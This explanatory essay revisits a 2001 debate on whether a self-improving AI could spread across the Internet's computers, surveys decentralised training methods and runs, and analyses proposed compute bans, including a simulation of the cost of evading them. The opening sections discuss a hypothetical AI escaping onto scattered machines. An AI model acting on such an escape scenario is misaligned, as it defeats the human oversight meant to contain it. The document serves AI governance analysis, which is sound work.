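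In his next post Rogers explained that a distributed system gets faster as it gains machines only up to a peak, after which it gets slower. Slow networks and complex problems make the peak come sooner. He expected an AI on the Internet to peak "very early indeed", and a competent seed AI to work this out beforehand and stay where it was. He considered firewalls largely irrelevant, since there were plenty of unprotected computers and the AI would gain nothing by taking them over.

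Rogers gave no formula, but Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses one that has the rise and fall he described:

speedup = p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1))

Here p is the number of machines, and the speedup is how many times faster they finish a job than one machine would. σ (sigma) is the fraction of the work that the machines can't split among themselves. If κ (kappa) is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup to 1/σ. If 5% of a program's work can't be split, the program can run at most 20 times faster, however many machines it uses.

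The term κ represents the overhead of keeping the machines' data consistent. Each machine may have to exchange updates with every other, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of machines. Ten machines form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Eventually each new machine adds more communication than useful work. Gunther compares this to the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. Performance peaks at p = √((1 − σ)/κ).

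The table shows the speedup when 5% of the work is indivisible. The values of κ are illustrative.

| Machines | No exchange of data (κ = 0) | Fast links (κ = 0.0001) | Exchange 100 times as costly (κ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With fast links, the system is fastest on about 97 machines and slower on ten thousand than on one. When each exchange takes a hundred times as long, it is fastest on about ten machines and slower on a hundred than on one.

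Rogers was therefore right that adding machines can make a system slower. Whether this would happen to an AI depends on σ and κ. Rogers told Yudkowsky to "Plug in the numbers and turn the crank", but he had no values for either, because nobody had built an AI to measure. For some jobs κ is practically zero. Gunther's example is searching a large body of text, where each machine can read its own share without consulting the others. SETI@home worked in much the same way.

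Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. Gunther describes John Gustafson's well-known modification, in which the job grows with the number of machines. The speedup can then rise almost in proportion to that number, although engineers have found this hard to achieve. An AI spread over many computers might not solve any one problem faster, but it could work on far more problems.

Rogers also offered indirect evidence. Many businesses would have paid well for faster versions of certain programs, yet nobody ran those programs on loosely connected machines. He attributed this to the rule "scalability, integrity, stability -- pick any two". This is reasonable evidence about programs such as airline booking systems, where two machines must never sell the same seat, but weaker evidence about AI, which might tolerate some inconsistency. He estimated that a day's work for an AI on a cluster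 in a basement might take years over the Internet, but showed no calculation.

### A mind with slow connections

Yudkowsky accepted that the Internet was slow and denied that this settled anything. To describe the slowness he used a ratio called S, which comes from Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a paper on the physical limits of planet-sized computers. S is the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time of one clock tick, the basic step of its processors:

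S = communication delay / one clock tick

Sandberg takes a tick in the brain to be about a thousandth of a second, the time a neuron needs to fire and recover. Signals cross about a tenth of a metre at about 100 metres a second, which also takes a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. A neuron can receive a signal from almost any part of the brain by the time it is ready to fire again.

A 1 GHz processor, which was fast for a home computer in 2001, ticks a billion times a second. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to reach a distant machine, the number of ticks before it arrives is S = 0.1 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10⁸, or a hundred million. A brain with the same ratio would wait about 28 hours for a signal to cross it. Sandberg's own figure for the Internet was about 3, which fits a tick as long as a neuron's but not a 1 GHz processor's.

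Yudkowsky agreed that a human brain spread over the Internet would slow down, but he expected a seed AI to change how it thought. It could send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest fast thought would be no larger than before, but it could have large slow thoughts, or a great many small fast ones. He argued that Rogers could calculate the delay but couldn't know "how much of an inefficiency this represents at the *cognitive* level".

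That was a good reply, but it applied equally to Yudkowsky's own claim that a redesigned AI could "take full advantage" of the Internet's computing power. Sandberg gives the claim some support. He points out that the brain already does much of its work in fast low-level systems, using slower high-level ones when needed, and conjectures that a mind with more such levels could tolerate longer delays. But this is only a conjecture, and a delay of a hundred million ticks is far longer than any the brain handles.

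Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, was the only person in the exchange who reported design work on the problem. He was confident that some parts of a digital mind would spread well over the Internet and others would not. He thought real-time conversation and perception needed a supercomputer or a powerful cluster. Some kinds of logical reasoning did too, because each step had to wait for the one before. Remote machines with good connections could breed populations of small procedures and consult a central server to test how well each one worked. Machines on slow modems could at least search for better settings for the system. His team had designed a framework for this, called Webworld, but had only "crudely prototyped" it.

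Goertzel thought machines scattered across the Internet were suited to evolving programs and tuning a system's settings, which are both ways of improving an AI. He wasn't writing about a ban, but Leitl's "AI@home" rule from the year before would have outlawed something very similar. By Goertzel's account, self-improvement experiments might run better across the Internet than the AI they were meant to improve.

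Yudkowsky agreed that part of the AI would be distributed and part would not. Rogers replied that this would not solve the problem. He thought any real AI would need strongly interdependent data, so the central part would still limit the AI's speed, and anything separate enough to run elsewhere would have almost no effect on that part. His conclusion follows if he was right about interdependence, but he based that premise on his general view of what intelligence requires. Goertzel's examples also weaken his argument, since better procedures and settings found elsewhere could improve the central part.

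### Finney's verdict

Finney took neither side, and thought the only correct statement was that nobody knew. He agreed with Rogers that few problems were suited to running across the Internet, and with Yudkowsky that someone might still design a mind that was. Existing AI programs were hard to split among computers, but they were also nowhere near human level, so he considered them a poor guide to whether a human-level AI could be split.

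Finney then noticed a circularity in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman, but it would have to be superhuman already to redesign itself for such a difficult network. If both conditions held, it would stay on its original machines. Finney allowed that an "idiot savant super-coder", which excelled at designing software but was poor at everything else, might manage the redesign.

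Yudkowsky accepted that an AI caught in this circle would have to wait until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this situation unlikely because he expected software to be the main obstacle. As programs improved, an AI might be able to take off using the Internet a month or two before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer. After another month or two, it would need only the hardware its makers had used to develop it.

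If he was right, denying an AI the Internet's millions of machines would gain only a few months, so those machines hardly matter to a moratorium. The authorities would have to stop the work on the developers' own computers, where Yudkowsky expected it to start. He had already said that he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the Internet initially, and imagined it starting on a "tight Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers with fast local links. Rogers considered a "basement AI" perfectly feasible too. Both men expected the first AI to appear on a local cluster rather than on scattered machines.

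### The evidence nobody had

To settle the argument, researchers would have needed an AI that they could run on a cluster and test on hard problems. They could then have delayed the messages between its machines by as much as the Internet would, and measured how far its performance fell as they added machines, which would have given real values for σ and κ. Repeating the test with a version designed for long delays would have shown whether Yudkowsky's redesign worked. To check whether Finney's circle was real, they would have had to see whether an AI confined to one cluster could produce that redesign itself.

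None of this evidence existed in 2001, because nobody had an AI nearly good enough to test. SETI@home had shown only that a job spreads well across many computers when its parts are independent, and Rogers did not dispute that. Someone could have run a weaker test with an ordinary learning program of the time, but no one in the exchange reported doing so.

The answer also depended on the technology of the day. John Marlow (2001) objected that everyone seemed to assume the Internet and computers of 2001, and asked why people couldn't link several basement clusters together. Rogers had limited his claim to existing infrastructure and whatever was likely to follow it "for quite some time". His claim could therefore have been right in 2001 but wrong two decades later, when developers had training methods that needed far less communication between computers.

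## How one model is trained on distant machines

Since 2001, engineers have measured how much slow connections hinder one kind of AI work, training. With the ordinary method, slow connections hinder training as much as Rogers expected.

In data-parallel training, every machine holds a complete copy of the model and reads a different share of the data. Each machine calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the correction needed. The machines average their gradients, make the same correction to every copy, and start again with fresh data. Each round is called a step, and a large run can take more than 200,000 steps.

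Averaging at every step keeps the copies identical, so the result is the same as if one large machine had processed all the data. But no machine can begin the next step until the exchange finishes. One slow machine therefore delays all the others, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A breakdown can force the machines to repeat the step.

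The exchange is large because the gradient contains as many numbers as the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one machine on a home line of 100 megabits a second would need:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1.6 trillion bits

1.6 trillion ÷ 100 million bits a second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If computing a step took 40 seconds, the machine would spend more than 99% of its time waiting. In his 2025 review for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla did a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Ordinary data-parallel training would have taken about 5,000 years at typical home upload speeds.

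### Exchanging less often

The simplest remedy is local stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the basic procedure of correcting a model after each small random sample of data. In the local version, each machine makes many corrections by itself before the machines average their parameters. If they average after every hundred corrections instead of after every one, they send a hundredth as much data.

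The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, because each adapts to its own share of the data. Their average may not perform well even if each copy does. Every participant must also hold and train the full model. Toth and Oprisa (2026) give this limit as their reason for trying a different approach in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a refinement of local SGD that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each participating machine or cluster, called a learner, starts from the same parameters and takes a number of ordinary steps alone. These are the inner steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the difference is its pseudo-gradient. The learners average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to make one outer update to the shared model:

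Δ = average over all learners of (old parameters − learner's new parameters)

new shared parameters = outer update (old parameters, Δ)

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Local SGD would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, which carries it partly in the direction of earlier updates, so it would go below 0.92 if previous rounds had also lowered the parameter. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

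DiLoCo found that learners could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data sent by a factor of 500. The loss grows with the number of learners. Sevilla cites results in which going from one learner to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, a run on 10,000 learners would need about six times as many operations as a centralised run of the same quality. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the eight learners measured.

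DiLoCo also leaves the connection idle most of the time and then sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the connection carries a small, steady load. Learners keep computing while a fragment is in transit, so they apply each update slightly late, but this makes little difference to quality if the delay is only a few steps. Streaming DiLoCo also sends numbers in a more compact format, and these changes together reduce the bandwidth it needs to about a hundredth of that of ordinary data-parallel training. It still keeps the learners in lockstep, so one that breaks down can stop the rest.

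### Sending smaller updates

Developers can also shrink each update. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods lose information. With error feedback, each machine records what it did not send and adds it to the next update, which recovers much of the loss.

SparseLoCo, the method behind *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines all three with DiLoCo's inner steps. If Δ is a machine's pseudo-gradient and e is its record of unsent corrections, then:

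update sent = quantise (largest values of (βe + Δ))

new e = βe + Δ − update sent

A correction too small to send can thus build up over several rounds until it is large enough. The factor β, slightly below one, gradually shrinks what is left over from earlier rounds.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model over the Internet. Each machine sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. They say that SparseLoCo produces better models than DiLoCo while sending less data.

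For the example 100-billion-parameter model, 150-fold compression would cut each exchange from 4.4 hours to about 107 seconds. The table shows how long a run of 100,000 steps would then take if each step needs 40 seconds of computing and the machine stops computing while it sends. Without any exchanges, the run would take 46 days.

| Machines exchange updates | Full updates | Updates compressed 150-fold |
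|---|---|---|
| After every step | 51 years | 170 days |
| Every 30 steps | 1.8 years | 50 days |
| Every 500 steps | 83 days | 47 days |

Compressing the updates or exchanging them only every 30 steps is not enough alone, but doing both nearly eliminates the delay. The table slightly overstates the compression, because Covenant's 146-fold figure is measured from four-byte numbers and this example uses two-byte numbers. With Covenant's method, each exchange would take about 219 seconds here, and the run with exchanges every 30 steps would last 55 days instead of 50.

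### Removing the wait

In April 2026 the Google team published Decoupled DiLoCo, in which learners no longer wait for each other. Each learner trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central synchroniser. Once a minimum number of learners have sent fragments, the synchroniser combines them, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If a learner fails, the others continue training, and the failed learner collects the current parameters when it returns.

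If the synchroniser doesn't wait for every learner, it may combine too few updates at a time. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed chips of different speeds and let the synchroniser proceed after receiving an update from a single learner, the average score on image tasks was 25.7%, compared with 37.6% when it waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period for more updates to arrive brought the score back up to 37.0% and still left no chips idle.

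Google has also used the method outside simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84, which is still eight times the speed of the home line in the example.

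The announcement makes the gain in reliability look larger than it is. With frequent simulated breakdowns, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of the computing useful, which the announcement compares with 27% for data-parallel training. But the technical paper also reports 58% for a version of data-parallel training that can continue on fewer chips after a breakdown.

### Splitting the model itself

In all the DiLoCo methods, every learner needs enough memory for the whole model. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, develops a rival method, but very few volunteers do own one of these machines.

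The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers, which process the data in turn. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and corrections travel back the same way. The machines must send these for every small batch of data, so compression matters even more than in DiLoCo. Orion-100B's developers reduced each set of intermediate results from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

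Larger models suit this method better. If a developer doubles the width of each layer, the messages between machines double in size, but the computing on each machine roughly quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time sending data.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis tested the method with ordinary contributors by training an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most of them consumer graphics cards on Internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each unit of computing yielded 63% as much training as in a centralised run on H100s, and the model learned nearly as well from the same amount of data. In smaller trials, models learned less well when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

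### What people have trained so far

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts the main runs on one scale.

| Run | Who supplied the machines | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved contributors, up to 14 sites at once | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
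| Covenant-72B (2026) | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at once | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | One company, renting 48 chips | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributed machines | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

The start-up Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-1 that DiLoCo could work between continents. The sites alternated between training for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for about eight, so they were computing 82% of the time. Training Consilience took nearly five times as many operations, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, where random guessing gets 25%.

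Covenant-72B is the strongest demonstration. Its participants alternated 20 minutes of training with 70-second pauses, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. The comparison is not controlled, because the models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023, but it does show that a model trained over the Internet need not be obviously worse than a centrally trained one of its size.

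The connection speeds in the Covenant report look wrong. Lidin and colleagues say that each participant stayed within 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about two gigabytes, which would take well over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second, and each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. The 70-second pause makes sense if the figures are really in megabytes. The links would then have been eight times faster than stated, and well beyond an ordinary home connection.

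Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developers stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. The run used about 1/700 as many operations as Covenant-72B's. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. The run showed that a model of this size can start learning when its layers are spread over five data centres, but it was too short to show how good the finished model would be.

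Post-training is easier to spread out than any of these runs. When a model learns from its own graded answers, separate machines can generate the answers without communicating with each other, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, using answers collected from more than 800 machines. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as training on them.

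This matters for a moratorium because self-improving post-training works in much the same way, as does Goertzel's Webworld design of 2001. There is only weak evidence so far that scattered machines can produce a better model this way, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They do not know whether the scattered machines or the training recipe caused this.

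### The gap with the largest runs

Training Covenant-72B took about an eighth of the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1. When Sevilla published his review in December 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the leading companies' models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

He found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest centralised runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

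The more recent runs suggest it will take longer. Between the INTELLECT-1 report at the end of 2024 and the Covenant-72B report in March 2026, the computing used by the largest run in the table grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. That is no faster than the frontier grew, so the gap would not have closed. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and one large project could reverse it. But Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B, which came later, both used less computing than Covenant-72B.

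Sevilla uses Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on lent computers, to judge how many machines decentralised developers could gather. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the DeepSeek-R1 run. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's figure directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Sevilla bases a higher estimate on Bitcoin, whose network of machines cost about $30 billion. The same money could build an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run.

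People run Bitcoin machines because the machines earn them money. An illegal training project could not recruit in public the way Folding@home did, and would have to pay strangers without attracting attention.

### How far this answers Rogers

Rogers's view that slow links rule out almost every AI design is no longer true of training. As Yudkowsky expected, a redesign overcame the delays. Human engineers did the redesign, so the circular problem that Finney noticed does not arise.

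Rogers's more careful claim, that adding machines helps only up to a point, has held up better. Each of Covenant-72B's participants was a small cluster with very fast links between its chips, and no more than 20 of them contributed to any round. Every participant downloaded the updates of all the others, so the pause should grow in proportion to the number of participants. If 20 participants pause for 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training, 200 would pause for nearly 12 minutes and 2,000 for almost two hours. Increasing the number of participants tenfold, from 200 to 2,000, would then make the run only a little more than twice as fast.

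This is a plateau, not the decline that Rogers predicted, and other ways of averaging avoid much of it. In a ring, for example, machines pass partial sums to their neighbours, and each sends about twice the size of the update however many take part. Adding learners would still reduce quality. By Sevilla's extrapolation, 10,000 learners would do the useful work of about 1,700, though no one has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many.

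Rogers was also talking about an AI that thinks across the Internet, and training results provide little evidence about that. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the next can start. If the layers are split across 16 machines and each hop takes 0.05 seconds, one token takes about 0.8 seconds. An AI could avoid this delay by running a whole copy of itself on each machine, as long as each machine is large enough to hold one.

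### One owner or many

The same methods work for distributed training, in which a company uses several data centres, and decentralised training, in which many strangers contribute one graphics card each. Kryś and colleagues distinguish the two because they pose different problems for authorities.

OpenAI and Google have already used distributed training for leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of this kind, although its title uses the word "decentralized". The run would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use more than 800 megawatts on average, so splitting the run would not hide it. The authorities would know which company to order to stop, and could punish it if it refused.

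The difficult case is a developer who splits a run into pieces that each look permissible. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Low-communication training makes it more practical to spread the pieces over several cloud companies. The companies could still discover the arrangement by checking their customers' identities and comparing records, but Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly. Orion-100B shows that the technical part is feasible. In that project, which was entirely open, one company rented 48 single chips from several providers and trained one model on them.

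Decentralised training is dangerous because there may be no central operator who can be ordered to stop. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants coordinate among themselves, so if the police seize some of the machines, the rest can reorganise and continue. With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only part of the model, so the owner of a seized graphics card may never have had the complete forbidden model.

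No such network existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and the 2026 training runs still relied on central components. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored every update and chose which to use, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. Pluralis-8B had a single gatekeeper program that admitted machines and assigned them their layers, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. A court order against a handful of companies would probably have stopped either run. Such an order might not prevent the next run, because Pluralis has published its code and anyone can set up another gatekeeper.

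## Where proposed bans draw the line, and what it costs to stay under it

A court can stop a training run only if a law forbids it. Current laws with compute thresholds require developers of very large models to test and report on them, but they forbid no training run, whatever its size. Bans exist only as proposals, the strictest of which is the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

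### MIRI's limits on training

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by their total FLOP. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. Runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

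Under these rules, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would both have needed approval, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal. Approved runs could use only techniques on an official whitelist. Scher and colleagues count ways of dividing work among chips as techniques, so low-communication training would probably need to be on the list.

Developers could still run experiments in the unsupervised range. One could train a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of INTELLECT-2, on about 52 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. If the model writes its own training data and that computing counts toward the total, the number might be closer to 10 billion tokens. Only the draft's separate limits on research could stop such an experiment.

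MIRI would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late, whereas they can estimate the FLOP before they start. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system needs, however, and MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10²⁴ is too few to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. If 10²⁰ were enough, sixteen H100s could train one in under two hours, and a register of clusters would not prevent it.

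The lower limit for existing models is meant only to prevent large changes to them. Scher and colleagues accept that no authority could stop people from using these models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them.

### Why sixteen chips

The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and keep it at a declared site open to inspectors. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job over any network.

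Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to fit the training limits. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with eight-bit numbers, a short format that speeds up training. If the chips do useful work half the time, which is optimistic, an illegal run on the largest unregistered cluster would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would take about a week to reach 10²², the level at which reporting starts, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. MIRI thinks that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it.

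The limit on post-training existing models is much easier to break. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could download a published model and push its post-training past the limit in one room, without connecting to any other site. This is a serious gap, because self-improving post-training is one of the main things a moratorium would have to stop.

Lowering the cluster limit would narrow the gap, and Scher and colleagues say that a limit of eight H100s might eventually be necessary. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI already concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect, whereas MIRI has chosen to ban clusters that inspectors may not be able to find.

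### Looser limits

Other proposals allow far more computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting every training run above a chosen ceiling. Its example limits, taken from other proposals, are 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. A cluster at that limit would contain about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

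Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to enforce a ceiling than on where to set it. They want chips that stop after a set number of operations or when a licence expires, records that follow each chip from the factory to its user, and legal controls on exports and production. They argue that a pause would need all three, and admit that the hardware changes in particular are not ready.

The proposal also includes a method for updating the limit. An expert panel would give new models a broad set of tests and adjust the limit when a model matched an earlier one's results with fewer operations. The tests would give the panel a measurable basis for its decisions, although they could miss the ability that matters.

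The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP as an example in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He also limits how fast anyone may run a finished model, to 10²⁰ operations a second. MIRI's draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues think controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares MIRI's limits with existing law. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

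| Rule | Training FLOP | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | The developer needs approval |
| MIRI's draft, existing models | 10²³ | The ban applies to further training |
| MIRI's draft, new models | 10²⁴ | The ban applies |
| Compute Pause Button, example figure | 10²⁵ | Training halts |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must evaluate the model's safety |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must disclose risks and report incidents |
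| *Keep the Future Human*, example figure | 10²⁷ | Training halts |

The figures differ so much because the rules have different purposes. California legislators wanted to regulate only a few large companies. MIRI wants a margin of safety because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, so it sets its limit below models that people already use.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and spent its early years arguing against attempts to slow AI down. "You want to relinquish AI research; I want to get it right," he told Leitl. In April 2001 he warned the Extropians that an attempt to avoid a small risk could lead "rogue factions" to build AI in secret. In June 2002 he wrote that he expected a slowdown to stop universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states.

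The following year he challenged supporters of regulation to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and said none of them had been able to. Hibbard quoted the challenge in his reply and answered that the danger of unregulated AI was reason enough to act, even though he couldn't yet say how to regulate it.

Two decades later, Yudkowsky was demanding a ban himself. His 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for a shutdown and for governments to restrict and track AI chips. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose numerical limits are the kind of specific rules he had challenged others to produce.

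Changes in hardware made such rules possible to write. When Ames called Leitl's request impractical in 2002, there was no special component to count. Leading AI developers now depend on specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on that dependence.

He wants a ban for a different reason. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, a report on a recent debate among former members of the list, describes him as convinced that a superintelligence built with today's opaque methods would cause human extinction. In 2002 he thought he could get AI right, but now he thinks nobody is on course to do so.

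Yudkowsky's worry in 2002 that a ban would stop the careful people first still applies, and MIRI has designed its draft around it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they propose a global ban led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to oppose a ban that only some developers obey, but it can't show that a ban on everyone would be worse than none.

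### Rahman's simulation

MIRI's limits on training and on clusters work together only if the owners of small clusters can't combine their clusters. MIRI knew this was a weak point. It set the threshold for connection speed at 25 gigabits a second because few connections outside data centres are that fast, and its proposal explicitly bans joint work over slower ones. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

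Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, tried to calculate how much it would cost to exploit this weakness. He built a simulator from published measurements of DiLoCo and related methods, and used it to search for the cheapest hardware that could complete an illegal training run. He assumes a well-funded developer and authorities actively looking for violations. Every site stays within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the sites communicate over home-grade connections of 100 megabits a second, with a delay of a tenth of a second. He considers only pre-training, the hardest stage to distribute across sites.

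The developer has at most 740 days for the training run, a limit that depends partly on the ban. At present it makes little sense to train a model for more than about four and a half months, because somebody who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake the run. A moratorium would slow growth in all three. After consulting the people who wrote the draft, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in chip performance per dollar, 50% in the efficiency of methods and 3% in spending, which makes a run of about two years worthwhile. So a ban that slowed the field would also make slow, secret projects more attractive.

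A long project gives informers and inspectors more time to expose it. Rahman thinks developers could still cross the limits in six months, but in his cheapest cases they only just reach their targets in two years, and would need at least four times as much hardware to finish in six months.

The simulator then estimates what the run is worth, measured as the FLOP that a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model:

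value of the run = operations performed × distribution efficiency × size penalty

Distribution efficiency is the share of the work that remains useful when it is spread across sites. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2 to 10% of the work, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging the updates of many sites that have learned from different data. In Rahman's cases, averaging alone leaves between 15 and 90% of the work useful, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Splitting a model that is too large for one site causes a further loss.

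The size penalty comes from limited memory. For any amount of computing, there is a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A developer with one huge cluster can enlarge the model as the computing budget grows, but one with many small sites soon lacks the memory to do so. The extra computing then goes into feeding more text to a model that is too small to make good use of it.

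| Target | Rule it would break or avoid | Hardware cost | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act's duties | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53's duties | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The targets already allow for the losses from distribution, but not for the size penalty. In the largest case, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Distribution reduces these to the equivalent of 10²⁶, and the size penalty to 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer gets about 8% of what the chips could have achieved in one place. Moving from the middle case to the largest multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the value by only about three.

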